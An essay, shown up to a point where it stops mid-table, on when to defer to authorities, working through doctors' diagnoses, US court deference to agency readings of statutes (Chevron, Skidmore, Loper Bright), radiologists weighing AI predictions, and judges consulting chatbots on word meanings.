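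A patient needs to check the doctor's answers more than her confidence in them. Lackey mentions a very modest doctor who doubts her diagnoses too much to believe them, though they are nearly always right. Her patients should rely on what she says, even though Zagzebski's thesis is about what an authority believes. The opposite fault, confidence in a doctor who is often wrong, is probably more dangerous to patients, because they can see confidence more easily than accuracy.

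When Frank has no results to look at, he can use indirect evidence. He can check whether Dr Shah is qualified, whether she earns money from the treatment she recommends, whether other doctors trust her, and whether she contradicts herself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom Lackey discusses, distinguishes the main questions in a field from secondary questions about what the evidence is and how leading researchers regard it. Two dermatologists may disagree about the cause of a rash but agree about which studies matter, and a layperson can learn something from whether each can describe the other's argument fairly.

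Lackey thinks disagreement among experts is an especially serious problem for preemption, because a patient who lets one expert's word replace all his evidence depends on having chosen the right expert. Suppose Frank asks a second doctor, who is also right 90 percent of the time and whose mistakes are independent of Frank's and the first doctor's. The doctors will both be right about 81 rashes in a hundred and both wrong about one, so when they agree, Frank can be almost 99 percent sure. He should be less sure if they trained together and read the same textbook. They will disagree about the other 18. If Frank has set his own evidence aside, he can only toss a coin, which gives him 81 + 9 = 90 correct diagnoses, the same as with one doctor. If he lets his own opinion break the tie, he gets 70 percent of the 18 right, for a total of 93.6.

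## Government agencies' readings of statutes: Chevron, Skidmore and Loper Bright

Frank can decide for himself how far to trust Dr Shah, but higher courts have told American judges how much weight to give an agency's reading of a federal statute it administers. For forty years after *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges often had to accept an agency's reading even when they thought another was better. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), leaving judges with an older approach from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), under which an agency's reading can influence a judge but can't bind her.

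Suppose that in 1958 Congress passed a Fish Labelling Act, which forbids shops to sell previously frozen fish as "fresh". A boat's crew superchills some cod, cooling it until about a fifth of the water in its flesh turns to ice, and a shop in Seattle sells it as fresh. The cod is stiff, but it still bends. The Seafood Office, the agency in charge of the Act, fines the shop $10,000.

The shop argues that "frozen" means frozen solid (reading A). The Office says a fish is frozen once any ice forms in its flesh (reading B). Judge Marsh looks at dictionaries, the rest of the Act and how people talk about fish. Before considering the Office's view, she is 60 percent confident in A and 40 percent confident in B.

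### Chevron and the judge's own reading

*Chevron* concerned whether a "stationary source" of pollution under the Clean Air Act could be a whole factory or had to be a single outlet, such as a smokestack. The answer matters when a factory adds a boiler that emits 50 tons of a pollutant a year and cuts 50 tons elsewhere on the site. If the boiler is a source by itself, it is new and may need a permit, but if the whole factory is one source, that source's emissions have not risen. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed states to treat the whole factory as one source, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule.

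The *Chevron* opinion gave judges a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the exact question. If it had, she applied what Congress decided. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, she had to accept any "permissible" reading the agency offered. Lawson (2025) argues in *Then What?* that the lower courts turned this passage into a general doctrine, and that the justices who decided the case did not think they were changing the law.

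Judge Marsh would probably call "frozen" ambiguous, since she is only 60 percent sure of A. Reading B is permissible, so the shop must pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) confirms that at the second step it did not matter whether the court would have adopted the agency's reading itself. In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Chevron* required a court "to ignore, not follow" the reading it would have reached on its own. This is very close to Raz's description of preemption. Judge Marsh may still believe that A is better, as Nora still believed that she owed £850, but she may not decide the case on that belief.

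An agency's reading could even displace a court's earlier reading. If an appeals court had adopted A as the better reading, the Office could still have insisted on B, unless the court had also held that the Act was unambiguous.

Agencies could also change their readings. Suppose a new president appoints a head of the Office who prefers A. Under *Chevron*, Judge Marsh would have to accept A, although nobody has learned anything about the word since last year. If the Office's reading counted because the Office was good at working out Congress's meaning, the reversal should make her trust it less. *Chevron* treated the Office more like Owen the manager, who can withdraw an instruction and give another, than like Owen the lawyer. The justices eventually explained this by presuming that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it wants the agency to choose.

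The first step of the test let a judge reject a reading that the statute clearly ruled out, which resembles Raz's possible exception for clear mistakes. But ambiguity is harder to spot than a stray 50p in the café's accounts. Judge Marsh has to use all the ordinary tools of interpretation to find out whether "frozen" is ambiguous, so she has done most of the interpreting herself before she knows whether she must defer. Judges also disagreed about how much doubt made a statute ambiguous. A judge who calls a statute clear at 60 percent confidence applies A in a case where a judge who requires 90 percent defers to the Office. Lawson reports that agencies won nearly 95 percent of the time once a court reached the second step, but did considerably worse at the first.

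### "Power to persuade, if lacking power to control"

In *Skidmore*, seven employees of a meat-packing plant in Fort Worth sought overtime pay for nights on call in the company's fire hall. They could sleep, play pool or listen to the radio, and alarms were rare. The federal official who administered the wage law thought that sleeping and eating did not count as work but that the rest of the time on call did. The trial judge had assumed that waiting could not be work, and the Supreme Court sent the case back.

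Justice Robert Jackson wrote that judges could properly use the official's view for guidance, though it did not bind them the way a higher court's ruling might. The view's weight would depend on how thoroughly the official had considered the question, "the validity of its reasoning", its consistency over time and anything else that gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

The words "lacking power to control" rule out preemption. "Power to persuade" suggests persuasive authority in the strict sense, but the list mixes two kinds of factor. A judge can assess the validity of an argument without knowing who made it. Thoroughness and consistency are facts about how the source has behaved, and can give her a reason to trust its conclusion even where she can't follow the argument. Jackson also mentioned that the official had a duty to administer the law, specialised experience,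 and more information than a judge was likely to get in a single case. None of this would matter if the official were only showing judges something, as Owen showed Ruth the date on the order form.

Suppose the Office sends Judge Marsh a memorandum pointing out that, under another section of the Act, fish is "thawed" only when no ice is left in it. This suggests that a fish with some ice in it is still frozen, and it raises her confidence in B from 40 to 48 percent. She then learns that the Office adopted B in 1961 after examining 3,000 fish and has kept it since, which raises her confidence to 55 percent, so the shop loses. If a law student had sent her the same argument about "thawed", she would have stopped at 48 percent and the shop would have won, so the last seven points are source-based weight.

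One of Jackson's reasons for giving weight to an agency's reading has little to do with who is more likely to be right. He thought the standards officials enforce and the standards courts apply in private lawsuits should differ only for very good reasons. If the Office fines shops under B while judges decide customers' claims under A, a shop faces two meanings of "frozen". That gives Judge Marsh some reason to prefer B just because the Office is enforcing it, even if the Office reads statutes no better than she does. McGinnis and Pillari (2026), in *Against Deferential Skidmore*, think *Skidmore* was originally about protecting employers who relied on official guidance, since an employer who misread the wage law could face double damages.

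Under *Skidmore*, the Office's view helps Judge Marsh reach a conclusion, and her conclusion decides the case, whereas under *Chevron* her conclusion did not decide it. If the memorandum and the 3,000 fish had left her only 45 percent confident in B, the Office's reading, she would have ruled for the shop under *Skidmore* and for the Office under *Chevron*.

### Loper Bright and the best reading

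The companies in *Loper Bright* were family businesses that fished for Atlantic herring. Federal law allowed the National Marine Fisheries Service to put observers on their boats, and the Service decided that the owners would sometimes have to pay for them, at up to $710 a day. Congress had named three groups that must pay for observers, and Atlantic herring boats were not among them. An appeals court found the statute unclear and deferred to the Service.

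Six justices overruled *Chevron* and sent the case back without deciding who should pay. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". A judge must therefore look for the best reading of a statute. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "If it is not the best, it is not permissible". If Judge Marsh is 51 percent sure of A after considering everything, she must rule for the shop.

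Judge Marsh should still consider the Office's views, since the Supreme Court quoted *Skidmore* with approval. Roberts thought that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities", but that their readings could be especially informative when they rest on facts within an agency's expertise. The Office may well know better than she does how much ice forms in superchilled cod and what it does to the flesh, but it has no similar advantage in knowing what Congress meant by an everyday word in 1958.

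*Chevron*'s defenders argued that if Congress wanted the Office to resolve doubts about "frozen", a judge who defers is obeying Congress, whether or not agencies are good at reading statutes. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, treated ambiguities as implicit delegations to agencies and argued that many questions that look like interpretation are partly about policy. Roberts replied that most ambiguities may be accidental. If nobody in 1958 had thought about partly frozen fish, Congress can't have chosen the Office to decide about it. The justices therefore disagreed mainly about what Congress had asked judges to do, and less about who has the most expertise.

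The ruling did not undo the results of old cases. Suppose the appeals court above Judge Marsh upheld reading B in 1998 because *Chevron* required it to defer, although its judges preferred A. That decision is still a precedent, so she must apply B. The Office's reading now binds her on the appeals court's authority rather than the Office's own, even if no judge has ever thought it the best reading.

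### When Congress lets the agency decide

Suppose Congress had instead forbidden shops to sell as fresh any fish that has been "frozen, as the Office defines that term by regulation". Real statutes contain clauses like this. Roberts cited a wage law that exempts workers who provide companionship to elderly or infirm people, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Congress can also leave an agency room to choose by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

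The Office issues a regulation under which a fish counts as frozen once more than 10 percent of the water in its flesh has turned to ice. The Office is choosing a number, as Helen chose the fifth of the month, not advising anyone about what Congress meant. Judge Marsh might have chosen 50 percent, but the Office's figure replaces hers.

She must still decide for herself whether Congress delegated the decision at all and how far the delegation goes, since the Office could hardly define tinned sardines as frozen. She must also check that the Office engaged in what the Supreme Court calls "reasoned decisionmaking", so she could set aside a limit that officials had picked at random. These questions are about whether the Office had the power to decide and used it properly. Nora could have refused a drunken arbitrator's award on similar grounds.

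As with Owen the lawyer and Owen the manager, the difference shows when the agency is wrong. If the Office only advises shops that "frozen" covers any ice, it can be mistaken about the law, but if it has the power to define the word, even a foolish 10 percent rule is the law, within the limits of the delegation.

The table shows what Judge Marsh does if she is still 55 percent sure of A after considering everything, and what she does if the Office later switches from B to A.

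| Legal position | She is 55 percent sure of A | The Office switches to A | Authority of the Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* | Applies B | Applies A | Preemptive |
| *Skidmore*, and *Loper Bright* without delegation | Applies A | Gives its view less weight | Source-based weight, plus whatever its arguments are worth |
| *Loper Bright* with delegation | Applies B | Applies A if the Office explains the change | Preemptive within limits |

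It can be hard to tell which of the last two rows a case belongs in. At oral argument in a companion case to *Loper Bright*, Roberts asked whether a statute authorising "reasonable" length limits for trucks raised a legal question for the courts or a policy question for the agency. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked where the line was. Nobody answered her, according to Lawson, and the eventual opinion said little about it either.

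Lawson thinks even *Chevron* could have gone in the policy row. A factory and a smokestack are both stationary and both sources of pollution, so studying the words harder may not help anyone choose between them. A judge could take the same view of the original Fish Labelling Act and treat the amount of ice allowed as a question of policy. The Office would then get back most of the power it lost in 2024. Lawson suspects this approach will tempt many judges, because agency cases are often technical and dull, and it is easier to check whether a decision is reasonable than whether it is correct. He guesses that *Loper Bright* will change few results.

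### How much an agency's expertise should count

Where Congress has delegated nothing, judges and scholars still disagree about the seven points that Judge Marsh added because of who the Office was. Lawson distinguishes two reasons for deferring. A judge may think someone else is likely to have the right answer, or she may want "a right answerer rather than a right answer", meaning the person who ought to decide. On his reading, *Loper Bright* rules out the second reason when an agency interprets a statute, but not the first. Judges might even give agencies a fixed weight on the kinds of question agencies usually get right. If Frank weighed Dr Shah's opinion correctly, he would side with her in every disagreement, and a judge might side with a very reliable agency almost as often. Unlike a judge under *Chevron*, though, she should stop if the agency's record got worse.

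McGinnis and Pillari would give an agency's legal conclusions no extra weight for expertise. They accept "educational" *Skidmore*, in which the Office can teach a judge about ice crystals as an expert witness would. They reject "deferential" *Skidmore*, in which the Office's view of the law counts for more because it is the Office's. Under the 1946 Act, they argue, courts must defer to agencies about facts but not about law. They add that the agency is usually a party to the case, so extra weight favours one side, and that if the Office's scientists could explain their reasons to its head, they can also explain them to a judge.

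That last point is convincing for arguments anyone can follow on paper, like the one from the word "thawed", but weaker where expertise consists of long experience that is hard to put into a brief. McGinnis and Pillari also allow weight for readings that officials adopted soon after Congress passed a statute, because those officials knew things about the period that modern judges don't. The Office adopted B three years after the Act, so Judge Marsh might keep some of her seven points. This weight is still source-based, but it comes from the date of the reading rather than the Office's expertise.

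Appeals courts have divided over the same issue. McGinnis and Pillari report that the Fifth Circuit saw little use for *Skidmore*, reasoning that if an agency's reading is the best one, it needs no deference, and if it isn't, it deserves none. But a judge has to find out which reading is best, and the agency's opinion may be part of her evidence, just as Dr Shah's opinion is part of Frank's evidence about his rash. If its critics are right, the Ninth Circuit made the opposite mistake when it accepted an immigration board's reading of a statute out of respect for the board's care and expertise, without first working out the best reading itself. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, quotes a dissenting opinion that called this "*Chevron* deference by another name".

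Gluck (2025), in *A year after Loper Bright*, found that the justices themselves did not once use the word "Skidmore" in the year after the decision. In three cases, however, the majority interpreted the statute and then cited the agency's longstanding agreement as evidence for its reading. Gluck calls this "shadow Skidmore". She compares it to the 1980s, when judges who had begun to rely on a statute's text still added some legislative history at the end of an opinion, a habit the justices later dropped.

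Agreement with an agency can be evidence, as it was when Frank and Dr Shah reached the same diagnosis independently. But it has weight only if disagreement would have had some too. If Judge Marsh settles on a reading first and mentions the Office only when it agrees with her, the Office has no influence on who pays the $10,000.

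## Radiologists given an AI system's assessment

A radiologist who consults an AI system about a chest X-ray may get only a number, with no argument to test, whereas Judge Marsh can ask the Seafood Office why it reads "frozen" as it does and test the answer.

Suppose Frank has had a cough for three weeks and Dr Shah sends him for an X-ray. Dr Okafor, the radiologist, puts the probability of pneumonia at 50 percent. The hospital's AI system, which has a better record than hers on chest X-rays, puts it at 30 percent. She can report the system's figure or choose one that takes both readings into account. Frank faced a similar choice over his rash, but Dr Okafor, unlike him, is an expert, and the hospital pays her for her judgment.

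### Lange on deferring to AI

Reporting 30 percent would follow a policy that Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls AI preemptionism. On this view, when an AI system has proved more reliable than its user, its output "replaces, rather than merely adds to" the user's own reasons. The view rests on the track-record argument that Raz and Zagzebski made about human experts. Lange grants that the argument looks even stronger for machines, which don't get tired and have no career to protect (though the companies that sell them have a large financial interest in their use).

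He rejects the view because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption get worse when nobody can see how the authority reached its answer. One is that an authority may have missed something the user knows. Dr Okafor could ask a colleague whether he had noticed Frank's age. With an AI system that is nearly always right, she may assume it has taken everything into account.

Another objection, from Lackey, is that people can get stuck with a bad authority. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, and Lange thinks AI systems lack such warning signs. This seems overstated for Dr Okafor's system, since a probability near 50 percent indicates uncertainty. The hospital can also test the system on old X-rays, whereas the woman in Lackey's example had no comparable way to test her community's racist views.

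Lange's remaining objection is that a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained AI output has no medical reasons left. This matters if Dr Shah rings to ask what Dr Okafor saw.

Lange therefore proposes a version of the total evidence view. In practice, the user should not defer, or should reconsider deferring, if any of four conditions holds. The examples are invented.

| Condition | Example |
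|---|---|
| The question is outside the system's validated domain | The hospital tested the system only on adults, and the patient is six |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | The system keeps reporting pneumonia in patients with pacemakers |
| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | A leading chest specialist reads the X-ray differently |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | Frank breathed in descaler fumes last week, and the system had only the X-ray |

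The rule ends with "Otherwise, U defers", where U is the user. Lange thinks that few current systems are reliable and checkable enough to justify this deference, but that some specialised medical imaging systems come close.

### Whether this differs from preemption

Suppose none of the four conditions holds for Frank's X-ray. Lange's rule then tells Dr Okafor to defer, so she reports 30 percent. She would have reported the same figure whether her own estimate was 20 or 80, so her reading makes no difference. On a real total evidence view, her reading would count for something, even if it only moved the answer from 30 to 33. In ordinary cases, then, Lange's rule gives the same result as preemption.

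Defenders of preemption also accept most of Lange's exceptions. In Zagzebski's example, a patient stops deferring to a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills a day, and Constantin and Grundmann's argument for preemption does not cover evidence the expert never had. The difference appears only after an exception applies, when Lange lets the user give the new information to the system and ask again, or weigh her own reasoning against its conclusion.

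How often Dr Okafor weighs the system's assessment instead of deferring to it therefore depends on the fourth condition. Radiologists usually have some notes about the patient, and a system that reads only images doesn't use them. If any relevant note is enough to require weighing, she will weigh nearly every case. If the note has to be important enough to change the diagnosis, she must work out its effect before she knows whether to defer. Nora had the same problem with her accountant when she wanted to accept his totals unless they were wrong by more than £500.

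So Lange's rule can be close to either preemption or weighing, depending on how the user reads one clause. Which reading is better depends on how well people weigh.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Some philosophers would say that there is no authority for Dr Okafor to defer to. On the usual definition, an epistemic authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does, and AI systems arguably know and understand nothing. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) reports that the philosopher Rico Hauswald sees three possible responses. We can deny that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are authorities, credit them with beliefs, or change the definition, as Hauswald does. For him, deferring to a system means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing what they suggest.

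Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. Bell prefers to keep the definition unchanged and reason about an AI system *as if* it were a human informant, wherever the two are alike in the relevant ways. For example, we can choose between two systems by looking at their records and possible biases, as we would with two doctors.

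Mizrahi argues that LLMs deserve no epistemic respect if they are "bullshit machines", meaning roughly that they produce text without regard for whether it is true. He also argues that they can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility for what they produce. Hauswald has replied in the journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" A thermometer has no regard for the truth either, and Frank can still use it to find out whether he has a fever. Likewise, a poor record would count against Dr Okafor's system, but a lack of regard for the truth would not.

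The argument from responsibility is harder to dismiss. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. A hospital can meet this requirement by having Dr Okafor sign the report. Frank then has somebody to complain to if the report is careless, but her signature does not settle whether she should have written 30 percent or 50.

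*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, but that a person who successfully makes a system her own can form a hybrid agent with it, and this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) hold that an AI system could be a source of authority without being an expert.

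For Dr Okafor's decision, which of these definitions is right matters less than how reliable the system is and how much its mistakes overlap with hers. But the hybrid view applies only when the person uses the system successfully, which raises the practical question of how often radiologists do. Researchers have tested this.

### Better predictions, but no better diagnoses

In the best-known test, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI system's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some assessed the same patients with and without the AI predictions, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's estimates changed. The test is now several years old. One of its two registrations dates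 the trial to January to May 2022 (Agarwal, 2023, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*), and the AI system, CheXpert, is from 2019.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient. They counted a condition as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50 percent. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the specialists.

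The researchers measured accuracy with a score called AUC. If you pick one patient with a condition and one without it at random, AUC is the chance that a reader gives the first patient the higher probability of having it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI system scored 0.85, which was better than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the system's predictions with the radiologists' own scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained useful information that the system's did not.

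When the radiologists saw the AI system's predictions, they moved their own assessments towards them, closing about 18 percent of the average gap between the two. But their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the system gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

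Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Dr Okafor's case illustrates the second mistake. Suppose that 15 percent of patients like Frank have pneumonia, or odds of about 0.18 to 1. The AI system's 30 percent is odds of about 0.43 to 1, which is 2.4 times as high, so its prediction, taken alone, is evidence *for* pneumonia. If Dr Okafor had reached her 50 percent from Frank's notes alone, without seeing the X-ray, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 1 by 2.4, which gives 71 percent.

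But she has seen the X-ray, and her 50 percent already reflects the faint shadow on it. A better reader of the same image estimates 30 percent. This suggests that she has given the shadow too much weight, so she should lower her estimate, perhaps to 35 percent. If she raises it to 71 instead, she counts the shadow twice, much as Nora counted the delay twice when she took £150 off an award that already allowed for it.

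The radiologists' actual behaviour fits a formula that contains both mistakes:

new log-odds = 0.26 × (log of the AI evidence) + 0.88 × (own log-odds)

Both numbers would be 1 for someone who weighed two independent pieces of evidence perfectly. With Dr Okafor's figures, the AI evidence is 2.4 and her own log-odds are zero, so the formula moves her estimate slightly in the wrong direction, from 50 percent to about 56.

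Giving the AI predictions too little weight would not have caused this by itself, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up more accurate than before. The researchers estimate that radiologists who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments, and seeing the AI predictions did reduce accuracy in those cases.

### Deferring, weighing and dividing the work

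The debate over diagnosis tended to treat what an ideal reasoner should do and what actual radiologists should do as one question, but these results show that the answers can differ. Dormandy and Lackey are right that somebody who could combine the two readings perfectly should weigh them, since 0.88 is better than 0.85. But the track-record argument is right about most of the radiologists in the experiment, who would have done better to copy the AI predictions because they couldn't weigh the two readings well enough to gain anything.

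Agarwal and colleagues used the results to work out who should read each X-ray, based on what the AI system predicted. They concluded that, instead of copying every prediction, hospitals should generally rely on the system alone when its prediction is confident and give many of the uncertain cases to a radiologist. If a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI prediction.

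Tushnet's imaginary court told officials to ignore hostile onlookers because the officials made more mistakes when they considered them. The hospital would have a similar reason for hiding relevant information from a doctor, odd as that may seem. It would exclude one source or the other in each case, so Dr Okafor would not have to decide which to trust while looking at a worrying shadow.

This policy works only if the hospital can tell in advance where people do better. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives some reason to think it can. Radiologists reading chest X-rays did not consistently beat the algorithms on average, but for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, they beat all eight leading algorithms on a large subset of patients. Those cases are like the rashes from Frank's rubber gloves, but a hospital has enough of them to check whether the pattern is real.

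Radiologists' difficulty in combining evidence is not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did best where people alone were better than the AI system, and in tasks that involved creating content. The first condition is awkward for anyone who recommends weighing the system's assessment against one's own, because the case for consulting the system is that it is more accurate than the person.

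But the comparison is demanding. Suppose a doctor is right 70 percent of the time, an AI system is right 85 percent of the time, and together they are right 80 percent of the time. The combination counts as a failure, although the doctor's patients are much better off than before.

### What happened in a hospital

The experiments gave people limited practice with an AI system, but more recent evidence from ordinary hospital work shows radiologists deferring more as they get used to one. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the tool reported at first, and 12 percent by the second year.

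Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the tool raises a false alarm. Suppose it reports 100 clots and 20 of them aren't there. Radiologists who reject 30 of the reports are dismissing at least ten real clots, while those who reject 12 are accepting at least eight false ones. If only five of the 100 are false, radiologists who reject 12 are dismissing at least seven real clots.

When radiologists diagnosed a clot but the tool had predicted none, the radiologist and the tool agreed that there was no clot in 54 percent of later scans taken within 30 days. This suggests that many of the original diagnoses were wrong, although treatment may have dissolved some of the clots between scans.

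The radiologists also differed greatly from each other. Some rejected half the clots the tool reported, and others accepted nearly all of them. They can't all have been weighing the evidence correctly, unless they were seeing very different patients.

Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, with no change in how many patients died. This is encouraging, but the study was not a randomised trial, and deaths are a crude measure of whether radiologists are missing clots. It also involved a different condition and a newer tool than the CheXpert experiment, so it can't show that practice stops double counting. Radiologists might reject fewer of the tool's findings because they have learned when it is right, or because they no longer check the scans carefully.

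### Losing the skill to notice mistakes

If Dr Okafor stops examining scans closely, she may eventually be unable to catch the system's mistakes. Lange calls this expertise atrophy. He supports the claim with argument rather than measurements, but invented numbers can show why the atrophy would matter.

Suppose an AI system is right about 950 X-rays in every 1,000. Dr Okafor reads each X-ray carefully, catches 20 of the system's 50 mistakes, and wrongly overrules it 10 times. Together they get 960 right, so her checking helps. After three years of approving whatever the system produces, she is out of practice. She now catches 8 mistakes and wrongly overrules the system 12 times, so together they get 946 right. She would now do better to defer every time, though that will make her even worse at reading X-rays.

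The loss is larger when the AI system starts making more errors. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the system starts to misread 200 images in every 1,000, Dr Okafor would catch about 80 of them at her best but about 32 when out of practice.

An experiment with doctors of different skill provides weak evidence that this is realistic. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that doctors who were not radiologists depended more on AI predictions and were more vulnerable to wrong ones. It doesn't show that deferring makes radiologists more like those doctors. The experiment also gives a reason not to blame every shared mistake on deference. Doctors were much less accurate when the AI prediction was wrong, but they did about as badly on those cases without AI, perhaps because the cases were harder.

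Lange thinks his account protects expertise because users have to keep watching for his four conditions. He also sees this as a reason for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values, since somebody has to notice when a condition holds. But the conditions take skill to apply. Dr Okafor can't spot recurring errors unless she can recognise an error. And when no condition seems to hold, she may copy the output under the rule, and checks such as whether the patient is over eighteen give her no practice at reading lungs.

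The hospital could instead have her record her own reading before she sees the AI prediction, even if it then uses the prediction. This would keep her in practice but save her no time. As a compromise, the hospital could have her do this for one X-ray in ten. At 2.8 minutes each, roughly the average in the CheXpert experiment, that is less than five hours' work for every 1,000 patients. The hospital could also compare her independent readings with the AI system's to find out whether she should still defer to the system.

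## Judges who ask a chatbot what a word means

Judges have begun to consult AI systems, mostly about the ordinary meaning of English words, though nobody has tested these systems the way a hospital can test its AI system on old X-rays before anyone relies on it. American judges often read statutes and contracts as an ordinary speaker would, usually relying on their own sense of the language and dictionaries. Since 2024, a few have also asked ChatGPT.

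### A trampoline in the ground

James Snell sank a trampoline into a garden, built a retaining wall around the pit and finished it with a decorative wooden cap. A child got hurt on the cap, and Snell wanted his insurer to deal with the claim. His policy covered landscaping but didn't define the word.

The Eleventh Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. Snell's statement in his application that he did not build recreational or playground equipment was enough to decide the case. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word before he realized the court didn't need to define it.

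Dictionaries had not settled for the judge whether the trampoline counted as landscaping. Some definitions seemed to require that the work make the land look better, which would rule out regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. Photographs of the trampoline made him doubt that it was landscaping, but he couldn't say why, and he distrusted the feeling.

So his clerk asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It answered that landscaping means altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths and fences. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that it can be. Google's Bard gave a similar definition, but it answered the trampoline question with a table showing a broad definition that included the trampoline and a narrow one that did not, and added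 that there was no right or wrong answer.

Newsom proposed that courts consider using such answers as "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries, mainly because of the training data. One of OpenAI's models had learned from over 400 billion words, from novels to comment threads, so he thought its output should usefully predict how ordinary people talk. He later decided that only his first question was proper, because a dictionary also explains a word and leaves the judge to apply it. He also reported that when he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan," it gave only the sled and missed the knitted hat that the word can mean in the American South. That would matter in a dispute over a shipment of toboggans to Alabama.

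### A robbery across a counter

Newsom tried again that September. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken the money and left, all in about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines treat a robbery as more serious if the robber "physically restrained" someone, and nothing suggested that Deleon had touched the cashier. Rosenbaum (2024), in *United States v. Deleon*, held that this provision applied anyway, because the court's earlier decisions covered any robber who leaves his victim no choice but to comply. All three judges on the panel followed those decisions even though they thought them wrong.

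Newsom knew of no dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The thirty answers differed in length and in their examples, but he found a common core in them, which was the use of tangible force, either by touching someone or with a device such as handcuffs. This supported his view that pointing a gun is not physical restraint. (One of Claude's answers also mentioned blocking a person's path, which is closer to what Deleon did.)

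The small differences between the answers worried Newsom at first, but he then decided that they made the models more useful, since people in the street would also phrase their answers differently. I don't think the comparison works. Asking ten people would have shown him how ten people use the phrase. Ten answers from one model differ largely because the company has set it to vary its wording, so they show how consistent that model's output is. A model that had learned the wrong meaning could repeat it in all ten answers. Asking three companies' models is better, but many models learn from the same large collection of web pages, so their agreement is a little like that of the nineteen courts that copied the first.

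### A dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), Judges Shanker, Howard and Deahl disagreed about whether there was enough evidence to convict Niya Ross of animal cruelty. Ross had left a dog called Cinnamon in a parked car in Washington on a 98°F afternoon, with the windows a few inches open, and came back an hour and twenty minutes later. By then firefighters had let the dog out, and an animal control officer thought she looked fine. A trial judge convicted Ross. On appeal, Shanker and Howard ordered an acquittal because the prosecution had not shown how hot the car was or that Cinnamon had suffered, and common knowledge could not replace the missing evidence.

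Judge Joshua Deahl thought it could. In his dissent he reported asking ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car in those conditions is harmful, and the answer was "Yes", it is "very harmful". He also asked about an earlier case, in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F. The answer was that it depended on the dog's health, coat and access to shelter. Both answers fitted what he already thought. He denied that ChatGPT is a good guide to common knowledge, since it had also correctly given him the forty-first element in the periodic table (niobium). But he thought that the truth of a belief was some evidence that it was common knowledge.

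Shanker responded by asking ChatGPT about the value of a ten-year-old Dodge in working order, and it estimated $3,000 to $5,000. The court had once held that a jury could not infer, without better evidence, that such a car was worth at least $1,000. A confident answer from ChatGPT therefore did not guarantee that the evidence met the legal standard. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and ChatGPT answered that it depended on things like mileage and condition.

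Howard wrote separately to approve of both colleagues' experiments, because they involved "no delegation of decision-making". He was more worried about bias and about judges who might paste confidential drafts into a chatbot. He sat on an AI task force that the D.C. courts set up in 2024, and he wanted judges to know what a tool does with their data before they use the tool.

### What the answers counted for

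The judges used the answers in different ways.

| Question | Kind of use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What "landscaping" means | Evidence of how people speak | Newsom valued the answer for the mass of ordinary writing behind it |
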